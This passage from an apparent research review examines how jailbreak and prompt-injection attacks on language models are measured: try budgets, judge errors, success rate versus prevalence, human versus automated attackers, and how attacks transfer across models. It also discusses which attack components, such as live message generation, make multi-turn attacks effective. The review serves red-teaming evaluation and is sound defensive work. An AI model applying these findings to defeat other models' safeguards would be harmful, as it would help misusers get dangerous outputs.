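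Feng and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how the chance of success varies across goals. When the number of tries N is large, the share of goals not yet achieved shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵃ, where a depends on how many goals have a chance close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses similar power laws for models that repeatedly attempt mathematical problems. Suppose half the goals remain unachieved after 100 tries each. If all goals were equally hard, 0.5¹⁰ of them, or 0.1%, would remain after 1,000 tries. With a = 0.4, about 20% would remain, because the goals left after the first 100 tries are mostly hard ones. A single value of p can therefore show why the number of tries matters, but it is poor for forecasting. Using 100 tries per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR at 1,000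 tries with an average error of under two percentage points.

They argue that success after many tries measures risk more faithfully, since attackers can automate their attempts. This seems right for someone running a script, but less so for someone typing into an app whose provider may close the account. The number of tries is part of the conditions of attack, and testers should choose it to suit the misuser they have in mind.

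### Turns, retries and restarts

A multi-turn attack gets extra tries in several ways at once. Let hₜ be the chance that the reply at turn t is a success, given that no earlier reply was. A single conversation of T turns then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

If the attacker can make up to m attempts at each turn and hold up to R conversations, and if all these attempts are independent, the probability becomes

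1 − [(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)]ᵐᴿ

If an attacker has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, a five-turn conversation with one attempt per turn succeeds about 10% of the time. Allowing three retries per turn, for four attempts in total, raises this to 33%. Allowing five such conversations raises it to 87%. The attacker is equally skilled in all three cases, but the target model answers up to 5, 20 or 100 times.

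Real attacks break the assumption of independence. A retry that uses the judge's criticism may do better than the first attempt, while repeating a request the target has firmly refused may do worse. A preparatory early turn helps only by raising hₜ on later turns. The formula shows how much a budget can affect the success rate, but it can't be used to calculate how one attack would do under another's budget. It is safer to run both attacks under the same limits, as Zhang and colleagues did when they found that the limits substantially changed the ranking of methods.

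Counting tries wrongly also makes results look more precise than they are. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with another operator or random seed. Scripts written from shared templates cause a milder form of the problem. If 1,000 scripts come in families of 25 that share a template, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 290 independent scripts.

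### Errors in the goals and the judge

Two attacks with identical budgets can still produce misleading figures if the list of goals doesn't match the intended distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues resampled 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks succeeded most often in this category. A high ASR there may only mean that chatbots answer acceptable questions.

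The judge is the other source of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. For an attack with one try per goal, the expected ASR is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true ASR of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46. Suppose there are 100 attacks on each model, of which 50 really succeed. On the first model, the judge correctly labels 45 of the successes and mislabels 15 of the failures as successes, which makes 60. On the second, it correctly labels 38 successes and mislabels 8 failures, which makes 46. The judge gives 80 correct verdicts in both cases, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal that it overcounts successes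 on one model and undercounts them on the other.

Such differences do occur. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ASR of 40% and Claude Haiku 24%, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 36% for Sonnet and 64% for Haiku. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the combination of attack and target model and was often close to chance. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes the many plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the study probably understates judges' accuracy over a whole test.

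The more tries an attack makes per goal, the more likely the judge is to record a false success. If a model never gave a harmful reply and the judge had an FPR of 1% with independent errors, an attack with 50 tries per goal would still have a measured ASR of 39%, and one with 392 tries would have 98%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

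Researchers who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) and (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) both equal 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, with error rates estimated from human-labelled replies.

The formula works badly with a weak judge. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, it divides by 0.1, so a chance error of 2 points in the ASR becomes an error of 20 points in α. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes this instability and notes that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. That assumption is false in the example with 0.60 and 0.46.

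In multi-turn conversations, a judge's error rates must refer to the same unit as the ASR, either the turn or the whole conversation. A judge might miss most bad turns but still detect that something went wrong in the conversation. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about judges that monitor multi-turn agents. It also warns that when a judge reports no failures, independent human labels are needed to put an upper limit on the true rate, since the judge may be unable to detect the failure in question.

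Judge error matters most when failures are rare. If 2 replies in 10,000 are bad and the judge's false positive rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 1%, or 50 times the true rate.

### Why a success rate is not a prevalence

Even an ASR with matching budgets and a perfect judge doesn't give the frequency of failures in ordinary use. Let P(c) be the share of real conversations that belong to context c, and f(c) the failure rate in that context. Then

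prevalence = Σ P(c) × f(c)

where Σ means adding up over all contexts. A test set has its own shares, Q(c), so its overall failure rate is Σ Q(c) × f(c). The two sums are equal if P and Q are the same, and otherwise only by luck.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations about multiplication, in which a failure means that the chatbot accepts a wrong answer. The numbers are invented.

| How the user raises the wrong answer | Real share, P | Test share, Q | Failure rate, f | Failures in the test | Weight, P/Q |
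|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions it in passing | 90% | 20% | 1% | 2 | 4.5 |
| Objects once | 9.9% | 30% | 10% | 30 | 0.33 |
| Insists for many turns | 0.1% | 50% | 60% | 300 | 0.002 |

The test has 332 failures, a rate of 33.2%. The prevalence is 0.9% + 0.99% + 0.06% = 1.95%. If the developer halved the failure rate among conversations with insistent users, the test result would fall to 18.2% but the prevalence only to 1.92%, because nearly all real failures come from the milder contexts.

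Reweighting corrects the skew. The tester multiplies the failures in each row by the weight P/Q and divides the total by 1,000. This gives (4.5 × 2 + 0.33 × 30 + 0.002 × 300) / 1,000, which is 1.95% again. The estimate can be imprecise, because the first row has only 2 failures and each counts 4.5 times. If that row had happened to have 4 failures, the estimate would have been 2.85%.

Now suppose 1% of real users paste in a worksheet with a wrong answer key, and the test set contains no such conversation. The weight would be 1% divided by zero, which is undefined. The failure rate for worksheets could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the prevalence is uncertain by one percentage point, about half of the original estimate. More test conversations of the other three kinds would not reduce that uncertainty. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which failures occur only in contexts that are very rare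 in the test and very common in deployment. Zero failures in 520 independent test prompts puts the failure rate for prompts like those in the test below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but it puts no limit on the rate in deployment without an assumption linking the test to real use.

Changing the weights also cannot correct a wrong value of f. For example, a measured f of 60% is too high if simulated users insist more cleverly than real ones.

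Angell and colleagues use the same mathematics under easier conditions, because a computer can calculate the probability that a model will write a given reply, and nobody can do this for a person's messages. To estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful reply to a fixed request, they create an unsafe version of the model, collect its replies and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. They reached similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies than they needed when they sent the request to the original model repeatedly. The method requires that the unsafe version can produce every reply the original can, which is the worksheet problem in another form.

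For failures too rare to show up in an ordinary sample of real conversations, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards. They add that this method would miss failures caused by a new model's new abilities if older conversations never use those abilities.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that a higher ASR for fraud than for hate speech is meaningful if both sets of goals match the harmful requests that users actually send, because it then shows which requests the model complies with more often in practice. If the makers of a dataset wrote the goals, one set may simply be easier than the other.

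### Existence proofs

Most of this doesn't matter for tests that aim only to show that a failure exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such "existence proofs" from their argument. If a chatbot has wrongly agreed even once that 17 times 24 is 398, the test has shown that this failure can happen, whatever the budget was and however few real users would have pressed the chatbot.

Kaur treats a reproduced failure as evidence that a model is capable of a behaviour. If the behaviour is rare, a clean result gives little evidence that the model is incapable of it. The strength of the evidence from a reproduced failure is 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure falsely reports one. With ε = 0.05, one such failure multiplies the odds that the model can behave this way by 20. After thousands of tries, however, at least one false positive is likely, so a person should read the transcript.

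The budget still affects how much an existence proof matters. If most models will produce almost anything after 10,000 tries, we learn little about any one model by showing that it can produce a particular reply. It is then more useful to know how many tries the reply took and what harm it could do.

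## Experiments that compare human and automated attackers

The best-known comparison of human and automated attackers comes from Scale AI, which sells red teaming services. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red teamers attack four defences, which are modifications intended to make a model harder to misuse. Each defence protected a version of Llama 3 8B, a small model. The red teamers tried to get the models to comply with 240 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful behaviours used to test chatbots.

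For each behaviour, one person had up to 30 minutes in a chat window, with no limit on turns. If this person only partly succeeded, a second person tried without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked any full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried and a second reviewer checked the result. A final check by GPT-4o could still reject a success. One behaviour could therefore take three attackers a total of up to 90 minutes.

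The researchers also ran six automated attacks on the same behaviours. Each tries to jailbreak the model with a single message, although it may test many versions of that message.

| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of the six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% (from an earlier paper) |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% (from an earlier paper) |

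On the three defences where the researchers tested both human and automated attacks, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. The researchers did not run automated attacks on CYGNET, which is proprietary, and took the zero success rates from its developers' paper. They warn against directly comparing the human and automated results for CYGNET because the system prompts may have differed.

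Li and colleagues also argue that automated success rates poorly predict how well a defence will hold up against people. For example, CYGNET looked stronger than RR against automated attacks, even though people broke it more often. But this is the only change in the ranking of the four defences, and it depends on automated success rates of zero for CYGNET that Li and colleagues did not measure themselves.

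The gaps between the defences are better evidence. The automated attacks broke RR on 20 behaviours and LAT on 24, which suggests the two are about equally strong, but people broke LAT 24 points more often than RR. LAT and DERTA were 58 points apart under automated attack but only 12.5 points apart under human attack. A developer who relied on the automated figures would have ranked the three defences correctly but badly misjudged how much the choice between them mattered.

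### Why this does not settle human against machine

The experiment varied both the type of attacker and the form of the attack, since only the people could hold a conversation with the model. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the automated method closest to what their red teamers did, because its code was not yet available. The people also had up to three attempts and could choose among three levels of randomness in the model's replies. One of the automated attacks dates from 2020, and the target model and automated attackers are far behind today's.

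Some of the differences in test conditions favoured the automated attacks. Two of these attacks used the model's internal workings, which someone at a chat window can't see. The judging was also slightly stricter for people. A human success needed the agreement of the attacker, a reviewer and GPT-4o, while an automated one needed only a reviewer and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues write that the results are not a one-to-one comparison and do not show that human red teaming is superior.

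A second experiment in the same paper shows how much the human result depends on time and expertise. Red teamers attacked a model that the researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology, using a test of 43 questions. They had no technical background in the subject and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total, or more than five hours per question. People then beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points, but they might well have lost under the original limit.

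Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset (MHJ). Other researchers often use it as a sample of how people attack chatbots, but it leaves out failed attempts and the model's replies. Li and colleagues also removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where misuse might do the most damage. The success rates in the table imply about 685 successes on HarmBench alone, so the published set seems to omit more than a fifth of them. Anyone who replays the dataset against a new model is using fixed scripts that people wrote in response to a different model's answers.

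### A result in favour of automation

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached the opposite conclusion using records of real players. Their company, Dreadnode, runs Crucible, a free website with security puzzles, such as making a chatbot reveal a secret string of characters. The data cover 1,674 users, 30 puzzles and 214,271 attempts between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least part of their attack solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried this way, while those who worked by hand solved 47.6%.

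The site verifies each solution cryptographically, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. But of the 347 cases counted as automated (a case is one user on one puzzle), 187 also included manual sessions. The purely automated cases succeeded 76.9% of the time and the mixed ones 63.1%. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, although the mixed cases did worse in their own data, perhaps because people switched methods when a puzzle was proving difficult.

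Users chose their own method, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Differences in which puzzles they tried don't seem to explain the gap. Applying the paper's manual success rate for each puzzle to the puzzles on which people used automation gives about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual figure.

Skill and persistence are more plausible explanations. Someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle is probably a better programmer than the average visitor, and more determined. The classification also skews the comparison, because the researchers' first pass labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual. A visitor who sent three messages and lost interest would count as a manual failure.

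Automated sessions also made far more attempts, averaging 472.5 against 8.0 for manual ones. We would expect 59 times as many attempts to give a large advantage even if each attempt were worse. Successful manual sessions were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that this difference is also partly due to selection, since people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve by hand in five minutes.

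Crucible's results are therefore good evidence that, on tasks with a definite answer, automation helps the kind of people who choose to use it. They are weaker evidence that it helps with getting harmful advice from a chatbot over a long conversation, where an attacker can't confirm success by checking for the right string.

### Which people, and at what cost

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried to compare human and automated attackers as fairly as they could, and explained why they were still dissatisfied with the comparison. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and the researchers ran a search program that repeatedly altered its attacks. The competition and the program had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination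 of task, model and defence.

At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the program succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. But hundreds of people may have tried a given scenario, and the program had only one run. Nasr and colleagues believe the program would have done considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

Comparing individuals gives a different answer. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two participants. The same data can therefore support the conclusion that people are much better than the program, slightly better, or worse, depending on how they are compared.

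Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why such comparisons are difficult. The first is that skill varies widely. In an open competition, most attacks may come from beginners or from people who keep submitting the same thing, so the average participant's results can make human attackers look weak. Crucible has the same problem. Its median user made 18 attempts, its most active user made 37,698, and 41.1% of users never solved anything.

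"Human red teaming" covers very different groups, even when researchers choose the participants. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by who took part, from crowdworkers to experts in a subject or in red teaming, and by size, from fewer than 100 people to more than 1,000. Most of Scale AI's red teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. They are a sensible choice for finding faults, but an ordinary misuser is unlikely to have their experience, so the red teamers' success rate may not apply to the public.

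The other reason is that a human attempt costs far more than an automated one. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that seven expert red teamers spent 144 hours on prompt injection, at a cost of about $20,000. They covered 42 combinations of task and goal, or about $480 each. A program can make many attempts for that money. Comparisons with equal numbers of attempts therefore tend to favour people, who can think about each message for minutes, while comparisons with equal spending tend to favour programs. Li and colleagues likewise expect that equalising costs might change their results.

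Automated attackers have also improved since these studies. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that learned by practising against other models. Its developers took prompt-injection tasks from a 2025 challenge, removed the attack that a person had written for each one, and had GPT-Red write a replacement. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded substantially more often than the human ones, though the paper adds that this does not make the model universally better than people. The human attacks were also fixed before the test began, so the people who wrote them could not adapt them.

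No one seems to have published the most important comparison here, which would test people and live automated multi-turn attackers on the same goals against a current model. Cost is presumably one reason, and the research community's habits may be another. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), 19 of 22 researchers who study red teaming had focused on single-turn exchanges, and only three described multi-turn work.

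### Five automated attacks under the same rules

Programs are much easier to compare with each other. Zhang and colleagues compared five multi-turn attacks using 159 HarmBench behaviours and four target models. The attacks were Crescendo, X-Teaming, ActorBreaker, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door. The last two write all their messages in advance and revise them if the target resists.

The researchers first ran each attack with its original settings and its own judge, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then gave every attack the same smaller budget, with at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judge models agreed. Finally, they combined the smaller budget with the three-judge rule. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

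| Attack | Original settings | Smaller budget | Three judges | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

In the original figures, Chain of Attack appears more than three times as effective as Crescendo. With both the smaller budget and the three-judge rule applied, Crescendo moves from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door moves from second to last. The smaller budget lowered results most for attacks that rely on backtracking or starting again, and hardly affected Crescendo. The three-judge rule lowered results most for Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, whose own judges give only a yes or no and are evidently lenient.

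The three-judge figures probably undercount successes, because all three judges must agree. If each judge recognises 90% of real successes and their errors are independent, all three will agree on only 73%. The rule may also be unfair to attacks that use a lenient judge, since such an attack presumably stops when its own judge reports a success, even if a stricter judge would not count it as one. Foot-in-the-Door might do better than 12.0% if a stricter judge guided it from the start. The three judges are also all language models, so they could all make the same mistake.

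Chance could also explain some of the difference between X-Teaming and Crescendo. With both controls, X-Teaming succeeded on 40 of 159 behaviours against GPT-5 and Crescendo on 29, which is too small a gap to be very reliable. Crescendo came first on the other three models, but by less than eight points each time. The evidence is much clearer that both are better than ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door, which they beat on all four models, usually by a wide margin.

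#### Which parts of an attack matter

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the differences. They started with Crescendo and replaced three of its parts in turn with those of the other attacks, keeping the best version of each part before moving to the next. The parts were the message generator, the method for rewriting failed messages, and the method for deciding whether to continue, retry or restart. Changing the generator made the most difference, and changing the other two parts had moderate effects.

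This fits the overall results, because Crescendo and X-Teaming are the only two of the five that write their messages live. But the researchers tried replacements in only one order and from one starting point. A generator that works badly inside Crescendo might work better with the parts built for it.

Another experiment tested whether an attacker needs many different strategies. X-Teaming's generator received a new strategy for each run. Crescendo's generator kept the same general strategy, and the researchers raised the randomness of its writing so that runs would differ. The rest of the attack was the same for both. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more gradually and eventually reached about the same level. A long list of strategies therefore may not help an attacker find more failures, since repeating one good strategy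 may work just as well.

Zhang and colleagues checked their analysis by combining Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's other parts. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models, although they used only one judge for this test. The result fairly strongly supports the claim that the parts have effects of their own.

The automated attacks in the 2024 comparison could not respond to the target's replies, an ability that seems to distinguish the better automated methods. The human advantage might have been much smaller over automated attackers that could.

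### Do several turns add anything beyond more tries?

A five-turn conversation gives an attacker five chances to get a bad reply, so it could succeed more often than a single message even if the earlier turns don't influence the later replies. Li and colleagues found that 91.6% of the successful human conversations on HarmBench took more than one turn. But people could take as many turns as they liked, and they might also have succeeded with several separate messages. The researchers suggest restricting people to a single turn in a future experiment.

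Song and colleagues compared the multi-turn scripts in MultiBreak with single messages that had similar goals. The scripts succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages succeeded least often, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points. The researchers conclude that requests that seem harmless in one message can become effective attacks in a conversation.

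Different programs wrote the single messages and the multi-turn scripts, so the gap may partly reflect which program was better. The researchers had also selected the multi-turn scripts for success, but they don't describe doing the same for the single messages. Choosing the five worst categories exaggerates the gain further, because some categories will have done badly by chance and would tend to improve in any second test.

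In the same paper, Song and colleagues also replayed whole scripts up to ten times against the same model, which shows how much repeated tries raise the success rate without extra turns. Some of their judges were very unreliable (one agreed with human labels on only 13% of a DeepSeek model's replies), so the two results given here come from pairs of judge and model with agreement above 90%. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the human-written MHJ scripts succeeded 48.8% of the time with one try and 77.5% with ten. With GPT-4.1 mini, a collection built from templates went from 58.2% to 93.0%. These gains of 29 and 35 points are not far below the largest gain that the paper attributes to turns.

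In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) used simple formatting rules to condense the user's side of each MHJ conversation into one message, which they sent to four models including GPT-4o. The condensed messages had success rates of 70.6% to 95.9%, up to 17.5 percentage points higher than the original conversations.

Several features of this test favour the single message. Ha and colleagues condensed each conversation in three ways, and their combined score uses the most harmful of the three replies, but they replayed the original conversation only once. They judged only the last reply in each conversation, whereas the single reply to a condensed message could cover everything the user had asked for. Replaying the original conversations as fixed scripts also put them at a disadvantage.

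Even so, the condensed message usually succeeded without containing any of the model's replies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these attacks work only because the model gradually commits itself over several replies. Perhaps people needed a conversation to discover what would work, but much of the effect came from the wording they ended up with. If so, someone misusing a model may need many turns to invent an attack but only one message to copy a known one.

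*George Ingebretsen's Shortform* describes an experiment that sent the same attack either as one message or spread over several. Some models and safeguards that resisted the single message failed against the multi-turn version, and the reverse also happened. Developers who test only one form can therefore miss failures, even if that form is stronger on average.

Some evidence also suggests that reading the target model's replies helps an attacker. In Tang and colleagues' test with false beliefs, the live attacker still beat the fixed scripts when both had the same strategies and number of turns. However, agreeing with a falsehood is a fairly mild failure, and the benefit may differ for requests that a model has been trained to refuse.

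A cleaner experiment would give one attacker model ten calls to the target for each goal. In one condition, the attacker would hold a ten-turn conversation. In the other, it would send ten separate messages, reading each reply before writing the next, but the target would start afresh each time. The goals and the judge would also be the same, so only the target's memory of the conversation would differ. Zhang and colleagues' software already counts calls this way, but they used it only to compare multi-turn attacks.

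## Transfer experiments: are the conversations fitted to one model?

A conversation that works on one chatbot may exploit a weakness that chatbots share or a quirk of that one. Testers need to know which, because they usually build their conversations on existing models and then use them on new ones. They can check by running the same conversations on a different model and measuring how much of the success remains, which researchers call transfer.

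An attack can overfit the judge and the set of goals as well as the target model. In the arithmetic example, an attacker overfits the target model if it learns that this chatbot gives way whenever someone mentions a teacher. It overfits the judge if it learns to draw out replies like "I can see how you got 398", which the judge counts as agreement. It overfits the set of goals if it has practised on the few hundred sums in the test and fails on others. Testing on a new target reveals only overfitting to the target model, so a high transfer rate with the old judge and goals is weaker evidence than it looks.

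### Replaying a script or sending the attacker

Papers use "transfer" for two different experiments. In a replay, the tester takes user messages written for one model and sends them unchanged to another. In a live transfer, the tester runs the trained attacker against the new model, and the attacker writes new messages based on that model's replies.

If a replay succeeds, the wording works on both models, and someone who copied the conversation from a website could use it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the new model may be resistant or the script may not fit its replies. In MultiBreak, Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate how naturally their scripted conversations flowed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.95 when GPT-4.1 mini was also the target but 0.71 when the target was Llama 3.1 8B. Llama tends to refuse briefly and end the discussion, so some of the scripts thank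 it for details it never gave.

If a live transfer succeeds, the attacker's general approach works on both models. A developer needs to know this before reusing an attacker on the next release. A failed transfer shows only that this attacker doesn't suit the new model, and a different attacker might. A live attacker can recover from an unexpected reply, while a replayed conversation can't, so live success rates from one paper aren't comparable with replay rates from another.

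### Measuring transfer

MultiBreak measures transfer from model i to model j as the share of successes on i that also succeed on j:

transfer from i to j = |Vᵢ ∩ Vⱼ| / |Vᵢ|

Vᵢ is the set of scripts that succeed on model i, and the vertical bars mean the number of scripts in a set. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tester sends the same 100 scripts to a weak model A, a middling model B and a strong model C.

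| Scripts that succeeded on | Also succeed on A | Also succeed on B | Also succeed on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (80 scripts) | – | 36 (45%) | 9 (11%) |
| B (40 scripts) | 36 (90%) | – | 8 (20%) |
| C (10 scripts) | 9 (90%) | 8 (80%) | – |
| All 100 scripts | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Transfer is 90% from B to A but only 45% from A to B, although the same 36 scripts succeeded on both models. The rates differ because each is divided by the number of scripts that succeeded on the source model.

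The 90% transfer rate to A is also not very informative, because A gives way to 80% of all the scripts. Transfer from C to B is more informative, since 80% of C's scripts work on B, compared with 40% of all scripts. Dividing each transfer rate by the share of all scripts that work on the target gives about 1.1 between A and B and 2 between B and C, in both directions. B and C therefore seem to share a weakness, even though only 20% of B's scripts work on C.

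### What replays have found

In *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 13 attack methods to write prompts for four source models, including DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then sent the same prompts to three smaller open models. The method that transferred best, which uses a single message, succeeded 43% of the time on average. ActorBreaker, the multi-turn method in the comparison, came fourth with 31%. It had averaged about 63% on the four source models in the paper's main tests, so its success rate seems to have fallen by about half on the new models. None of the three targets was a leading model, and success rates would presumably be lower against one.

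Xu and colleagues count every prompt written for the source model, including those that failed there, so an attack can have a higher success rate on the new model than on the source model. They also report the ratio of the new model's success rate to the source model's, which means little without the rates themselves. One method had by far the highest ratio, 2.62, but only 11% of its prompts worked on the new models. It had succeeded on 2.5% of goals against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and dividing by so small a number probably inflated its average ratio.

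The best evidence on replays against more recent models comes from *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by much of the team that made MultiBreak. The researchers trained an attacker only against Llama 3.1 8B, rewarding variety as well as success. The attacker writes all of a conversation's user messages in advance. The researchers generated ten attacks per goal and sent them unchanged to several newer models, and did the same with attacks from older methods. The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench goals, first with one attack per goal and then with ten.

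| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 68.6% / 98.1% | 13.2% / 52.8% | 10.7% / 35.2% |
| SEMA (also trained, multi-turn) | 70.6% / 98.1% | 6.3% / 24.5% | 5.7% / 23.3% |
| ADV-LLM (trained, single message) | 69.2% / 95.0% | 0.0% / 3.1% | 0.6% / 6.3% |
| Crescendo (prompted, multi-turn) | 34.0% / 74.2% | 10.7% / 40.9% | 3.1% / 18.2% |

The three trained attackers are almost equal on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Claude Opus 4.6 their one-attack success rates are 13%, 6% and zero. Crescendo succeeds half as often as SEMA on Llama but clearly more often on Claude. Success on a small open model is evidently a poor guide to which attack will work on a stronger one. This is awkward because researchers do most of their training on small open models.

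The number of tries also affects how large the loss looks. CoFiBreak's success rate on Claude is about a fifth of its rate on Llama with one attack per goal, and more than half of it with ten. The ten-attack rate on Llama is close to 100%, so the ten-attack comparison understates how much easier Llama is to attack. The loss also depends on the new model. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same scripts succeeded 45.3% of the time with one attack and 89.9% with ten.

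### What live attackers carry over

He et al. tested live transfer with TRACE, their attacker that gives different turns different amounts of credit during training. When trained only against GPT-OSS-20B, TRACE succeeded on 83% of HarmBench goals against that model, with one conversation per goal. It succeeded on 56% against Llama 3.1 8B, but did much better against some other models.

This may be partly because models react differently to being pushed. He et al. found that attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on GPT-OSS-20B rarely did. An attacker that practises on only one of these models learns how careful it has to be with that model.

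Training on two targets helped. A version of TRACE trained on both GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on about 84% of HarmBench goals against each. Across three sets of goals, it averaged 90% against Qwen2.5 7B, which it had not trained on, compared with 91% for a version trained on Qwen itself. However, Qwen was the only one of the three models it had not trained on. The two training targets were also harder to attack than Qwen, so the benefit could come from their difficulty as much as from their number.

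Attackers trained on harder models tend to transfer better, but simple averages can exaggerate this. In one comparison, four attackers with the same design were each trained on a different small open model and allowed three tries per goal. The two trained on the more resistant models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, succeeded 82% and 85% of the time on the other three models, compared with 73% and 56% for those trained on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. But each average covers a different set of targets. The Qwen-trained attacker's average includes Llama, while the Llama-trained attacker's includes Qwen, which is easier to attack. On Gemma and Mistral, which neither of these two had trained on, both averaged about 80%.

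The attacker trained against Mistral was weaker than the one trained against Gemma, succeeding on Llama 42% of the time compared with 66%. This may be because Mistral was the easiest of the four targets, so the attacker didn't have to learn much to succeed against it.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, report the most striking failure of transfer. Their attacker, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, had an average success rate of 98% across that model and three other small open models when allowed three conversations of up to five turns per goal. On GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded between 1.2% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of goals, under stricter rules that allowed one conversation per goal and counted only the last reply. Under the same rules, it succeeded 71% of the time on Llama. The paper's averages imply a success rate of only about 14% on GPT-OSS-20B even under the looser rules,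 so the stricter rules aren't the main cause of the low figures.

When Park and colleagues trained the same kind of attacker against GPT-OSS-20B itself, it succeeded 88% to 96% of the time under the looser rules, depending on the training settings. It also averaged 96% to 99% on the four other models. The first attacker reached only 14% because it had been trained against a different model, and a developer who tested only with that attacker would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable GPT-OSS-20B is.

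### Changing the judge and the goals

A transfer rate close to 100% needs checking for the other two kinds of overfitting. According to He and colleagues, the two-target version of TRACE succeeded on 96.7% of goals against GPT-4o and 93.1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each goal got five tries, and the judge was Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. When Song and colleagues compared an earlier Llama Guard with human labels, its false positive rate was zero on replies from GPT-4.1 mini, 18% on replies from a small Gemini model and 60% on replies from a small DeepSeek model. With an 18% false positive rate and independent errors, five tries would produce an apparent success on 63% of goals even if the target never gave a harmful reply. Llama Guard 4 may well be more accurate, but a success rate above 90% isn't convincing without the judge's error rate.

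Testing with a judge that had no part in training makes it harder to mistake a judge's quirks for successful attacks. TRACE's usual test judge also supplied its training reward, so He and colleagues repeated their main comparison with two other judges, and TRACE still outperformed the older methods. Park and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, so their 98% result can't be explained by the attacker exploiting its training judge, though the test judge could still make mistakes.

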